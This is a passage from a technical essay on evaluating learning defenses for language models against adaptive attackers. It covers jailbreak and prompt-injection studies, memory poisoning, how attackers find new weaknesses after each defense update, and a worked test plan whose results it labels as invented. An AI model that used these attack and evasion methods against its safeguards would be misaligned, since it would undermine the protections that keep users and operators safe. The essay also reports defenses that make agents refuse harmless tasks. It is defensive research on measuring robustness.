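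Attacks also spread while most accounts remained unpatched. After 10% of successful break-ins, the victim used the same text against someone else within a week. Of the reuse that the researchers saw over two weeks, 81% happened on the first day. Each player had a separate defense, so one player's patch did not protect the others. A company that screens every customer's requests with the same classifier can protect them all with a single update.

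A defense can't learn from a breach that nobody notices. Breaches were easy to detect in Tensor Trust because the game recorded the money that attackers stole. But someone who gets weapon-making instructions from a chatbot has no reason to report it. The *Rapid Response* benchmark avoids this problem by treating an automated judge's verdicts as correct. Against an attack that its judge misses, the Self-Evolving Defense is no stronger than its frozen copy.

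### When one success is enough

Learning is most useful when each failure does little damage. *Rapid Response* describes two situations in which quick updates could prevent serious misuse. In one, the attacker needs many exchanges with the model over a long period, which gives the developers time to step in. In the other, people first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, and so reveal the method before anyone uses it for something dangerous. The paper warns that rapid updates alone may not be enough if a single answer could cause great harm.

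For that kind of harm, a low average success rate over a long stream can be misleading, because later refusals lower the average without undoing the early successes. When Le and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo on 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on the earliest ones, while the memory was still empty, but rarely after that.

In such cases, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Suppose 20 attackers arrive one after another, each with a new method that has a 5% chance of working. A defense that learns only from successful attacks does not change before the first success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if the defense permanently blocks each method after it first works.

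## What can be measured when attacker and defender keep adapting to each other?

When attacker and defender both keep changing, the attack success rate can fall because the defense has improved, because the attacker has got worse, or because the defense happens to suit the attacker's current strategy.

### A defense that improves in circles

Suppose there are only three attacks, A, B and C, and a defense can hold two rules. After each breach, it adds a rule that blocks that attack, first deleting its oldest rule if it is full. The attacker always makes the best response, which here is any attack that the current rules don't cover.

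| Version | Rules held | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attacker's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | A |
| 2 | A | blocked | succeeds | succeeds | B |
| 3 | A, B | blocked | blocked | succeeds | C |
| 4 | B, C | succeeds | blocked | blocked | A |
| 5 | C, A | blocked | succeeds | blocked | B |
| 6 | A, B | blocked | blocked | succeeds | C |

The attacker succeeds every time, and version 6 is identical to version 3. But developers who test each new version on the two most recent attacks will see a perfect score from version 3 onward.

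The score against the current attacker can even rise while the defense keeps repeating the same cycle. If the attacker starts sending each attack nine more times after it has worked, the share of attacks blocked goes from 0% to 90%. If the defense had room for a third rule, the contest would end after three breaches.

Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs or simulated robots ran into this problem decades ago. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish improvement against current opponents (local progress), old opponents (historical progress) and new opponents (global progress). They report that earlier experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress. The most common outcome was a cycle in which each side abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

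The cycle in the example occurs because the defense forgets its rule against A just before needing it. Cycles can also occur without forgetting, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one option and loses to another.

A contest can also stall when one side gets too far ahead. An attacker who fails every time can't tell which changes would help, and a defense that learns from breaches gets nothing to learn from. The defense's score stays perfect because the attacks no longer test it in a useful way.

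### Testing every generation against every other

In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed saving the best individual from each generation and, at the end of the run, testing it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Testing against later opponents too gives a full table of every defense against every attack. The usual score compares only opponents from the same moment, so both sides change from one score to the next. With the full table, an evaluator can hold one side constant. In the example, the column for attack A shows the forgetting, because the attack works again at version 4.

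Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used such a table at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. They trained a language model to write prompt injections while training other models to resist them. In a smaller controlled run, the attack success rate against one defender repeatedly rose and fell as the defender learned to stop one strategy and the attacker switched to another. An attacker that was only reusing old strategies could produce much the same curve. But when the researchers tested saved copies of the attacker against saved copies of the defender, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the defenders, both early and late.

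They also found that attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good mainly at beating that defender and did worse against others. In early runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so they trained it against many defenders with different strengths.

A full table contains only the attacks found during the run. It can show past progress, but a defense that beats every past attacker may still lose to the next one.

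### How much could a best response gain?

Exploitability measures what the strongest possible opponent would gain. With L(d, a) again as the chance that attack a succeeds against defense d, the exploitability of d is

E(d) = [max over a of L(d, a)] − V

where V is the success rate when both sides play as well as possible and may choose at random. In the example, a defender who secretly picked two of the three rules at random before each attack would hold any attacker to one success in three, so V is 1/3. A best response to any version in the table succeeds every time, which gives each an exploitability of 2/3. By this measure, version 6 is no better than having no rules at all.

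Outside small games, nobody can calculate the maximum that a best response would achieve. As with robust accuracy, evaluators have to rely on the best attack they can find, which gives only a lower bound. Search methods can raise this bound, but they don't show how far below the maximum it remains. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, ISMCTS-BR, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search to learn a best response to a given game-playing program. The search is even harder against a defense that learns, because the best response is a plan for the whole horizon and may include poisoning.

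One way to look for strong responses without chasing the latest opponent in circles is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It works in rounds:

1. Test every attack found so far against every defense found so far.
2. Calculate an equilibrium, a random mixture for each side such that neither could gain by switching alone.
3. Train a new attack against the mixture of defenses, and a new defense against the mixture of attacks.
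4. Add both to the collection and repeat.

If a newly trained attack gains almost nothing, the mixture of defenses may be close to unexploitable, or training may have failed to find a better attack. The measured gain is therefore only a lower bound on how exploitable the mixture is.

The same equilibrium can be used for scoring. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which weights each test by its share of the equilibrium mixture so that redundant tests don't distort the result. If a log holds 90 copies of attack A and 10 of attack B, a plain average gives A nine times the weight of B, but the number of copies doesn't affect the Nash average.

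| | Success of A | Success of B | Average over the log | Nash average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter X | 10% | 60% | 15% | 26.7% | 60% |
| Filter Y | 30% | 20% | 29% | 26.7% | 30% |

Filter X looks twice as good as filter Y on the ordinary average, but only because most of the log consists of copies of attack A. Nash averaging gives A a weight of two thirds however many copies the log contains, and the filters tie. An evaluator worried about a determined attacker would still prefer Y, because its worst case is half as bad as X's.

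*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Nash averaging can end up judging agents on just a few tasks and cannot give important tasks more weight. None of these schemes gives any weight to an attack that nobody has recorded.

### Nine rounds of Go

The board game Go provides a clear test of whether beating old attackers protects against new ones. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. The adversary won by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones.

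Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that after KataGo's developer began training the program on such positions, the updated program defended well against the original adversary. But each time, researchers could produce a new adversary by training an earlier one further. In the table, "search" is the number of steps KataGo looks through before choosing a move.

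| KataGo version | Search per move | Win rate of the new ring-attack adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the added training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, causing it to give up two stones for nothing in return. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

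Tseng and colleagues then ran the contest themselves for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program on games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the new program. Finally, they tested every adversary against every version of the program.

With at least a modest amount of search, each version could usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The program's training data still included games from every previous round, which probably prevented forgetting. The program therefore made clear historical progress, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the ninth version, even when the program searched 65,536 steps per move. Training that adversary took about a quarter as much computation as training the program.

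The researchers also trained a fresh adversary from an early copy of the 2022 one. It never played against the intermediate versions of the program. After training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, it won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. A fresh attacker is therefore not always the strongest. An evaluator who relied on it alone at 4,096 steps would have missed that the ninth adversary could win ten times as often even when the program searched 16 times as much.

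The full table also showed that the ninth adversary beat versions 5, 6 and 8, which had held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions had only seemed more robust because the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

The attacker moved last in all these tests, against a frozen program. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defense. They suggest, but did not test, a defense that updates while an adversary is still learning to beat it.

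### Why attack logs can't rank two defenses

Companies often have logs of real attacks and would like to use them to choose between defenses, but attackers adapted those attacks to the defense in use at the time. Suppose filter X checks links thoroughly but handles unusual wording poorly. Attackers learn to avoid links, so a log of 100 attacks on X contains only wording tricks, of which 30 succeeded. Filter Y handles wording better but doesn't check links. When the company replays the log against Y, only 10 attacks get through. After the company switches to Y, the attackers switch to links and every attack succeeds.

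The replay measured how Y handles attacks that people had aimed at X. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the link attacks happen only if the company uses Y. The replay can also make Y look worse than it is, if the recorded attackers are unusually good at a technique that Y handles badly but would seldom have tried it against Y. Evidence collected after a defense changes, such as the later attacks in the Tensor Trust records, avoids part of this problem because it includes attackers' responses.

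### Regret and policy regret

The theory of online learning has a precise way to express the difference. Suppose a defender chooses one option x_t in each round t, such as which filter to run, and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The loss f_t(x_1, …, x_t) can depend on all the choices so far, because the attacker may have reacted to them. Regret is the defender's total loss minus the total for the best single option y in hindsight:

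regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

(If the defender chooses at random, both totals are averages over the random choices.)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison describes an impossible situation. The attacker reacts to what the defender really did, while the defender somehow gets the results of having secretly used y. They define policy regret, which lets the attacker react to y from the start:

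policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

If the attacker ignores the defender's earlier choices, as a static attack suite does, the two quantities are the same.

They can differ as much as possible when the attacker remembers. Suppose a company can run a strict or a lenient filter each day for 100 days. If it runs the lenient filter on day 1, an intruder steals a password and does 1 unit of damage on each of the other 99 days, whichever filter the company runs on those days. If it runs the strict filter on day 1, the intruder never does any damage.

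A company that starts with the lenient filter loses 99. Its regret is zero, because on every later day the other filter would have done just as badly, but its policy regret is 99, because it would have lost nothing by using the strict filter throughout.

Arora and colleagues use such an example to prove that no learning method can guarantee low policy regret against an attacker with unlimited memory. An attacker who knows the method can work out which filter the defender is more likely to choose on day 1 and punish that choice forever. With two filters, the defender makes that choice with probability at least one half, so the expected policy regret over 100 days is at least 49.5. This regret grows in proportion to the number of days, and nothing the defender learns after day 1 can reduce it.

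A guarantee becomes possible if the attacker reacts only to the current choice and the previous m. The method is to keep each option for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and treat the batch's average loss as a single observation. By round m + 1 of a batch, the attacker has forgotten the previous option, so the remaining losses show what the current option costs once the attacker has adjusted to it. If the original learning method has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

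τ × R(T/τ) + T × m/τ + τ

over T rounds. Longer batches reduce the middle term, which covers the rounds when the attacker is still reacting to the previous option, but they leave fewer observations to learn from.

Suppose R(J) is the square root of J and m is 1. With 1,000 rounds and batches of 10, the bound is 210, or 21% of the rounds. With a million rounds and batches of 100, it is 20,100, or about 2%. In general, regret that grows with the square root of T becomes policy regret that grows with T^(2/3), so average policy regret per round still shrinks toward zero.

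This result favors slow changes, but frequent changes can undo more of an attacker's progress. It also compares the defender only with fixed options from a known list. An attacker who has stolen a password or copied the update rule doesn't forget it after m rounds, so the guarantee doesn't apply to some of the most damaging attacks.

Low regret can even require bad decisions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that uses rewards instead of losses. A player earns half a point for repeating the action used in the last two rounds, a full point for switching after two identical actions, and nothing if the last two actions differed. The best plan is to always repeat one action, which earns half a point per round. But this plan has high regret, because in every round a switch would have earned twice as much. Any player with low regret must earn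 very little.

The 2018 paper argues that such cases are unlikely when the opponent pursues its own interests instead of trying to make the player regret its choices. It proves that the conflict disappears if both sides use low-regret learning methods whose choices change only slightly when a few recent moves change. Many attackers care more about getting money or data than about making the defender regret its choices, but they don't have to use learning methods of this kind.

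### Attackers who do not anticipate

A recent result on security games gives a stronger guarantee under a narrower assumption. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender divides protection among targets at random, and attackers who know the probabilities choose the best targets. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the number of attackers, their types, and the number of targets each one hits change arbitrarily from round to round. Their method's expected regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even if the defender sees just the combined outcome of each round's attacks. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

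The attackers are "non-anticipating", meaning that who attacks in a round, and how intensively, can depend on everything that has happened so far but must be settled before the defender makes that round's random choice. The attackers then see the resulting strategy and respond to it.

The guarantee therefore covers attackers who react within a round, but it bounds regret rather than policy regret. Regret compares the defender with the best fixed strategy against the same sequence of attackers, even though a different defense might have attracted different attackers. The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows the list of targets and what each type of attacker wants. For a language model, that would be like knowing every jailbreak technique in advance and being unsure only which ones people will use next.

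### When both sides retrain

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a multi-round experiment with a new attacker in every round. The classifiers in the experiment identify an encrypted connection from the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets. A censor could use such a classifier to block certain applications. The attacker tries to get around the censor by adding padding and delays, so that blocked traffic looks like traffic from a particular permitted application.

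In each round, the researchers trained a new traffic generator from scratch and tested it against the current censor. They then trained a new censor from scratch on the original data plus that round's disguised traffic. The table shows how often the censor misclassified the disguised traffic as the chosen application. Round 0 is before any retraining, and PANTS-BB is the strongest rival method by the end.

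| Round | NetGuise | PANTS-BB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 17.8% |

Each round of retraining helped the censor less, cutting NetGuise's evasion rate by 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and then 3.3 points. If each further fall were 55% of the one before, the rate would level off near 40%. Four rounds are too few to rely on that pattern, but nothing in them suggests that retraining alone would stop the evasion.

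The generator moved last in every round. The censor kept only the latest round's disguised traffic, much like the defense with room for two rules. The reported scores pair each generator with the censor from the same round, so they don't show whether later generators found new disguises or returned to old ones that the censor no longer detected. Testing the round 0 generator against the round 4 censor would help answer this.

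These rates were also measured with a generator that sees all 30 packets before changing the first, which is impossible on a live connection. When the generator had to handle each packet as it arrived, its average success rate against fixed censors was 33.2% on the same dataset and 5.6% on a dataset of mobile traffic.

In another test, the censor watched the first 100 packets instead of 30, which cut evasion from 82.4% to 26.1% with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary traffic. The defender moved last in this test. The generator still altered only the first 30 packets, and Wu and colleagues did not let it respond to the longer window, so the result is not a fair comparison with four rounds of retraining, even though it looks much better.

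### Measuring what a defense forgets

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) measured forgetting directly in a language model that updates its weights during use. This model, the defender, had to follow complicated rules from its developer while another model tried, over several messages, to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a copy of it after each group and tested each copy on all five groups.

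The table shows how often the defender followed the rules. Forgetting is the drop from a group's best score to its score at the end of training, averaged over all groups except the last.

| Learning method | Groups not yet seen | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
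| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The last three methods change the model's weights, and SDPO also learns from written feedback. Putting past examples in the prompt gave no clear benefit. SDPO's 75.2% covers scenarios the model had already trained on, so the 61.2% is a better guide to how it would handle new ones.

Each saved copy faced every group of scenarios, which is not the same as facing every generation of the attacker. A defender could still handle all 100 scenarios but lose its ability to stop an older method of attack. The attacker adapted throughout training, but the main results don't include a test of the final model against a separately trained attacker, so they don't show how exploitable that model was.

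### Learning in a loop, then freezing

Some systems described as co-evolving stop learning before anyone uses them. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to rewrite suspicious requests into safer instructions for a chatbot. During training, a scoring model rated the chatbot's answers, and the guard tried again after failures. The system stored these attempts and used the best ones to update the guard. For the tests, the guard was frozen and could no longer use stored attempts. It could still retry within a single request, but it carried nothing over to the next.

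AutoDAN-Turbo then attacked the protected chatbots for up to 20 rounds per request. It succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests, depending on the chatbot, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without a defense. Prompts it had prepared against the unprotected chatbots succeeded on 4.4% to 8.8% of requests when used on the protected ones, so feedback from the guard helped the attacker a little.

The attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, moved last, but it had also supplied some of the attacks used to train the guard, although on different requests. The low attack success rates are good evidence that the guard learned to handle AutoDAN-Turbo's methods. They provide less evidence about how it would handle an attacker with other methods, and none about whether it would keep up with attackers if it continued learning while in use.

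### Bringing in an outsider

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used their trained attacker to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, then to test the finished model. The attacker moved last, since it could query the frozen model and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers had trained it only against models up to GPT-5.5. Training it further against GPT-5.6 might have revealed weaknesses that it missed, just as Go adversaries found new weaknesses after each update to KataGo.

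*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) introduces AdvGame, which trains an attacking and a defending language model together, as the earlier method Self-RedTeam did. The researchers then froze the defender and compared attacks by its training partner with attacks by three existing programs, PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR and TAP rewrite a prompt after reading the target's replies, while GCG uses the target's gradients to find a string of text that makes it comply.

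| Defender | AdvGame's own attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's defender did far better than the original model against all four attackers, so what it learned also helped against attackers it had not trained with. But GCG succeeded more than twice as often as the attacker it had trained with, and against GCG the defender was no better than Self-RedTeam's. None of the three outside programs was designed specifically to attack AdvGame, so even the 25.3% success rate is only a lower bound on what a best response could achieve.

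## How should a defense that learns be evaluated?

An outside attacker can reveal weaknesses that a training partner missed, but an evaluator also has to decide when the defense may learn, what it may learn from, and in what order the attacks arrive. Researchers have proposed methods for most of these choices. Each method removes a particular error, so testing a defense with lasting memory requires several.

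### Six steps for test-time defenses

Croce and colleagues ended their study of nine image defenses with six recommendations, which extend the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues:

1. Make attack images on the underlying static model and try them on the full defense. Include altered images that failed to fool the static model, and consider making others on different public models.
2. Run black-box attacks, including one that sees the classifier's scores and one that sees only its final label, to check that the defense is more robust than its static model.
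3. Run a strong white-box attack on the full defense, with several loss functions and restarts.
4. If the gradient is missing or vanishes, use BPDA and try several approximations.
5. If the defense is random, average over the randomness with EOT or fix the random numbers at each attack step.
6. Build an attack for the particular defense, and check that it does more damage than the general ones.

The last step also tests the attack. The AID-purifier paper used a tailored attack that did no better than images transferred from the static model, which should have raised doubts about the attack. When Croce and colleagues attacked the defense directly, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% on transferred images.

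These steps test whether adapting to the current input or batch helps. They don't cover lessons that build up over weeks, or inputs from other users that change the defense in the meantime. The comparison in the second step is still useful for an agent with a memory if an empty memory replaces the static model.

### Scoring before learning

Test-before-update scoring, which Weng and colleagues used for AgentAntibody, keeps a defense from getting credit for attacks it has already learned from. Researchers who study data streams call this "test-then-train" or "prequential" evaluation, and they use it because a stream has no natural division into training and test data.

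Weng and colleagues also mixed 15 or 20 harmless tasks into each stream of 80 attacks so that the defense could learn from false alarms. They gave every simulated agent its own memory.

An evaluator can score the first encounter with each attack family separately to show how much a stream repeats the same families. In the invented ten-attempt log at the start, the attacker succeeded on all three first encounters and none of the seven later ones, so the overall success rate of 30% describes neither group well.

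*OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes a defense for groups of cooperating agents. Each time one of eight new attacks entered the stream, the defense's success rate dropped by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, then recovered within five to eight rounds. A simpler learning defense that had no way to detect such changes kept getting worse. The size of these drops depends on how different the new attacks are from earlier ones, so evaluators should explain how they chose the attacks.

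It also matters whether a defense's memory carries over from one type of attack to the next. In its main experiments, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) restarted a learning guard for each type, so the guard could not forget one type while learning another. The paper then had a single guard learn ten types in turn. Against attacks encoded in Base64, the guard's success rate was 100% with full training and 86% when training stopped early.

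### Testing in date order

Malware researchers have dealt with a related error. Developers often split programs from several years at random into training and test sets. The classifier then trains on malware that wouldn't have existed yet in real use, and a single variant can help it recognize the rest of a family.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It used F1, which combines the share of malicious apps that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With random splits, two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

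They proposed three rules:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must be realistic.

Breaking the third rule can greatly change a score. After training on data that was 90% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on test data with the same share of malware, but 0.30 on test data with 10% malware, which is close to the real-world share.

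Tests of agent defenses often contain a much higher share of attacks than real use would. Suppose a defense stops 95% of attacks and blocks 5% of ordinary tasks. In a test with 80 attacks and 20 ordinary tasks, it would raise 76 correct alarms and one false one. In a service where one task in a thousand is an attack, it would raise about 53 false alarms for every correct one. A defense that learns from reported false alarms would also learn different things in the two settings.

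Pendlebury and colleagues summarize performance over time with a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, for k = 1 to N − 1

A classifier that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A defense that improves from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8 has the same AUT. In their tests, a third classifier, based on deep learning, had the best AUT over two years, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. The evaluator of a learning defense should therefore publish the whole curve.

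An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. It also lets evaluators choose the period they care about, such as the next three months.

An evaluator can test an agent defense by introducing attack families in order of publication. The first rule is harder to follow when the defense uses a language model, because the model's training data may already describe the attacks. Using this order also doesn't adapt old attacks to a new defense.

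### A copy that stops learning

Le and colleagues compared a defense that kept learning with a version frozen after 100 requests, but their reported rates include those first 100 requests, when both versions could still learn. A cleaner comparison would copy the defense at a set point, let only one copy keep learning, and score both only on later requests.

The result depends on when the defense's memory is frozen. A defense frozen after five attacks will usually have more left to learn than one frozen after 500, so a careful evaluator would try several freezing points. A copy with an empty memory shows how much the stored lessons contribute in total. Another copy could hold the same number of rules learned from unrelated attacks, to check whether any long list of warnings makes the agent more cautious.

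Such caution can affect ordinary users too. When Le and colleagues gave an agent 14 rules learned from 11 harmful episodes, it refused 5.1% of harmless tasks, up from 0%.

Both copies of the defense can face identical cases if the stream is static, but a feedback-driven attacker will send them different attacks as soon as their replies differ. The evaluator is then comparing two different runs under the same rules, and needs more repetitions to tell a real difference from chance.

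### Putting an attacker in the stream

In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Wang and Luan (2026) recommend testing defenses that change over time on streams with adaptive attackers. They want evaluators to measure detection rate, cumulative harm and the system's long-term usefulness. They also ask for tests that combine several kinds of attack, and for standard reporting of budgets, access and defense costs.

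Cumulative harm can rank defenses differently from attack success. One way to calculate it is to give each attack a weight w_t for the damage it would do if it succeeded, then add up w_t × y_t, where y_t is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. If one defense lets through ten insults with a weight of 1 each and another lets through a single theft of customer records with a weight of 100, the first allows ten times as many successful attacks but a tenth of the harm. Wang and Luan don't specify how to set such weights or how strong the attacker should be.

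*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a more detailed protocol for defenses that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the defense's rules and optimizes text to get past them. Where possible, the attacker also forges the labels that record where data came from, or persuades the user to approve a harmful action. Evaluators measure attack success, ordinary tasks completed, extra computation, and how often the system asks the user for approval.

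The protocol also includes a plan for interpreting the results, set in advance. If attack success stays near zero under a strong attack, these defenses are better than the previous generation. If it rises sharply, the earlier scores weren't measuring security. The protocol is written for fixed rules, but evaluators of learning defenses could also decide how to interpret their results before seeing them.

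### Why one stream is one sample

Testing a fixed classifier on 1,000 images gives roughly 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, but when a defense learns from a stream of attacks, the result of the fortieth attack depends on what the defense learned from the first 39.

Suppose a defense faces 80 attacks, and what it learns first depends on which attack comes first. In half of the possible orders it learns a broad rule, and 2 attacks succeed. In the other half it learns a narrow rule, and 14 succeed. The attack success rate averages 10% across orders, but a single run will give either 2.5% or 17.5%.

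Treating the 80 attacks as independent gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9% in the first case and about 11% to 27% in the second. Both miss the true average. A longer stream would not fix this, because the defense would still have learned its first lesson only once.

The evaluator therefore has to start each run from the same initial state, with a new order and new random numbers, and treat each run as one observation. In this example, the standard deviation between runs is 7.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points, and averaging 40 reduces it to about 1.2.

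Weng and colleagues tested their defense on 36 separate streams (nine agents with four models each), which is much better than one. But they shuffled each agent's cases only once, so their results don't show how much the order mattered. Random orders are also a poor test of how the defense would do against an attacker who chooses the order, as Chen and colleagues did against DENT.

### Choices that change the score

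An evaluator should state what the attacker can see, including whether the attacker can see the update rule, the current memory, the random numbers, and any alarms or verdicts. The most informative tests cover both an attacker with full access and an outsider who sees only the replies.

The attack budget can matter just as much. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) first attacked each defense for 25 rounds, with ten attacks per round. A filter on the model's output and a defense with several layers leaked nothing, and none of the others failed completely. When the attacks continued for up to 500 rounds, those two still leaked nothing, but every other defense had a critical leak within 300 rounds.

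The attacker's full budget includes queries, working time and money. The defender also has a budget, which includes computing power, people to review updates, and reports of successful attacks.

User reports of breaches may be late or missing, and Wang and Luan list delayed feedback among the main obstacles to defenses that adapt. If attacks arrive at ten an hour and a user reports the first breach two days later, the defense will face another 480 attacks before it can learn anything. If users notice only one breach in five, an average of five breaches will happen before the first report. Tests with instant and perfect feedback should therefore also be run with realistic delays, missing reports and some wrong ones.

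Evaluators should also state whether the attacker or the defense moves last. An attacker who can't try again after the final update can't reveal weaknesses that the update introduced. People should check a sample of cases by hand for the same reason that a separate grader is useful, and the sample should include some cases that both the judge and the grader marked as safe.

Finally, measuring ordinary use can distinguish defenses that perform similarly against attacks. Weng and colleagues tested a version of AgentAntibody that abandoned the whole task whenever it recognized an attack. On AgentDojo, this change lowered attack success from 3.8% to 2.8%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 57.5% to 13.8%. Evaluators should also count approval requests, because a defense that asks the user to approve everything leaves the user to spot the attacks.

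### A worked test plan

The following plan combines the published proposals rather than following any one of them. It tests an agent that handles a company's email and writes a new rule after each reported breach. Before starting, the evaluators write down the threat model, the budgets, the feedback the agent will get, and what each possible result would mean.

1. **Static stream.** The evaluators collect 100 attacks from ten families and 400 ordinary tasks. They introduce the families in order of publication, shuffle the cases within each period, and score every case before the agent may learn from it. They repeat this 20 times with new shuffles and random numbers.
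2. **Frozen control.** Halfway through each run, they copy the agent and stop one copy from learning. Both copies then face the same remaining cases.
3. **Snapshot attack.** An attacker who can read all the rules gets 500 tries at each of 20 goals against the frozen copy.
4. **Live attacker.** An outsider who sees only the agent's replies gets the same goals and the same number of tries. The evaluators run this attack against both copies, with ordinary tasks arriving throughout.
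5. **Poisoning attacker.** The attacker sends 200 messages and then makes one planned attack. In a separate version, the messages are meant to make the agent refuse ordinary invoices. The evaluators also run the planned attack without the 200 messages.

The evaluators run the last three tests once for each of the 20 memories that the stream produced, so the results don't depend on a single history. They also test a fixed filter for comparison. All the results in this table are invented.

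| Test | Fixed filter | Memory frozen halfway | Memory still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static stream, second half: attacks that succeed | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| Snapshot attack: goals reached | 70% | 80% | – |
| Outsider: goals reached | 55% | 60% | 35% |
| Planned attack without poisoning: success | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Planned attack after poisoning: success | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 88% | 87% | 84% |
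| Ordinary tasks completed after invoice poisoning | 88% | 87% | 65% |

The learning agent's 3% and 35% are compatible because they come from different tests. Each attack in the static stream was written for some other system and gets one try, while the outsider gets 500 tries and can revise the attack between them. The 3% estimates how well the agent handles known attacks, and the 35% estimates how well it withstands a persistent attacker.

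The snapshot attack reaches 80% of the goals, while the outsider reaches 35% against the learning agent. The frozen control separates two causes of this gap. Hiding the rules lowers the rate from 80% to 60%, and continued learning lowers it from 60% to 35%. A company worried about outsiders should use the 35% figure. If someone might steal the memory or rebuild it on a private copy, the 80% figure is a better guide.

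The frozen memory does better than the filter on the static stream but slightly worse against the outsider. The five-point difference might be chance. If it persists in further runs, the stored rules are probably too closely tied to known attacks, and the agent's advantage depends on learning quickly. The evaluators should then repeat the live test with a week's delay before each update.

Poisoning reverses the ranking, with the planned attack succeeding in half of the runs against the learning agent and a fifth against the filter. That would be a strong reason to choose the filter if anyone could change the agent's memory by emailing it, but it would matter less if only trained staff could approve new rules.

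If the outsider did worse with 500 tries than the static attacks did with one, the outsider's attack program would probably be broken or too weak. If the outsider did better against the learning agent than against the frozen copy, the evaluators should check whether new rules had replaced or interfered with useful old ones. They should also publish the spread between runs, because an average of 35% could mean that every run was near 35%, or that half were near zero and the rest near 70%.

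### What laboratories and institutes do

Large developers mostly test their defenses in rounds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of attack programs against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacks use prompt injection to try to make the agent send out private information.

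The attacker doesn't know that information in advance, so the programs optimize each injection on invented secrets and conversations, and the evaluators score it on different ones. The attacker always sees the model's output and sometimes also sees some information about output probabilities. Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defenses that had done well on their static tests.

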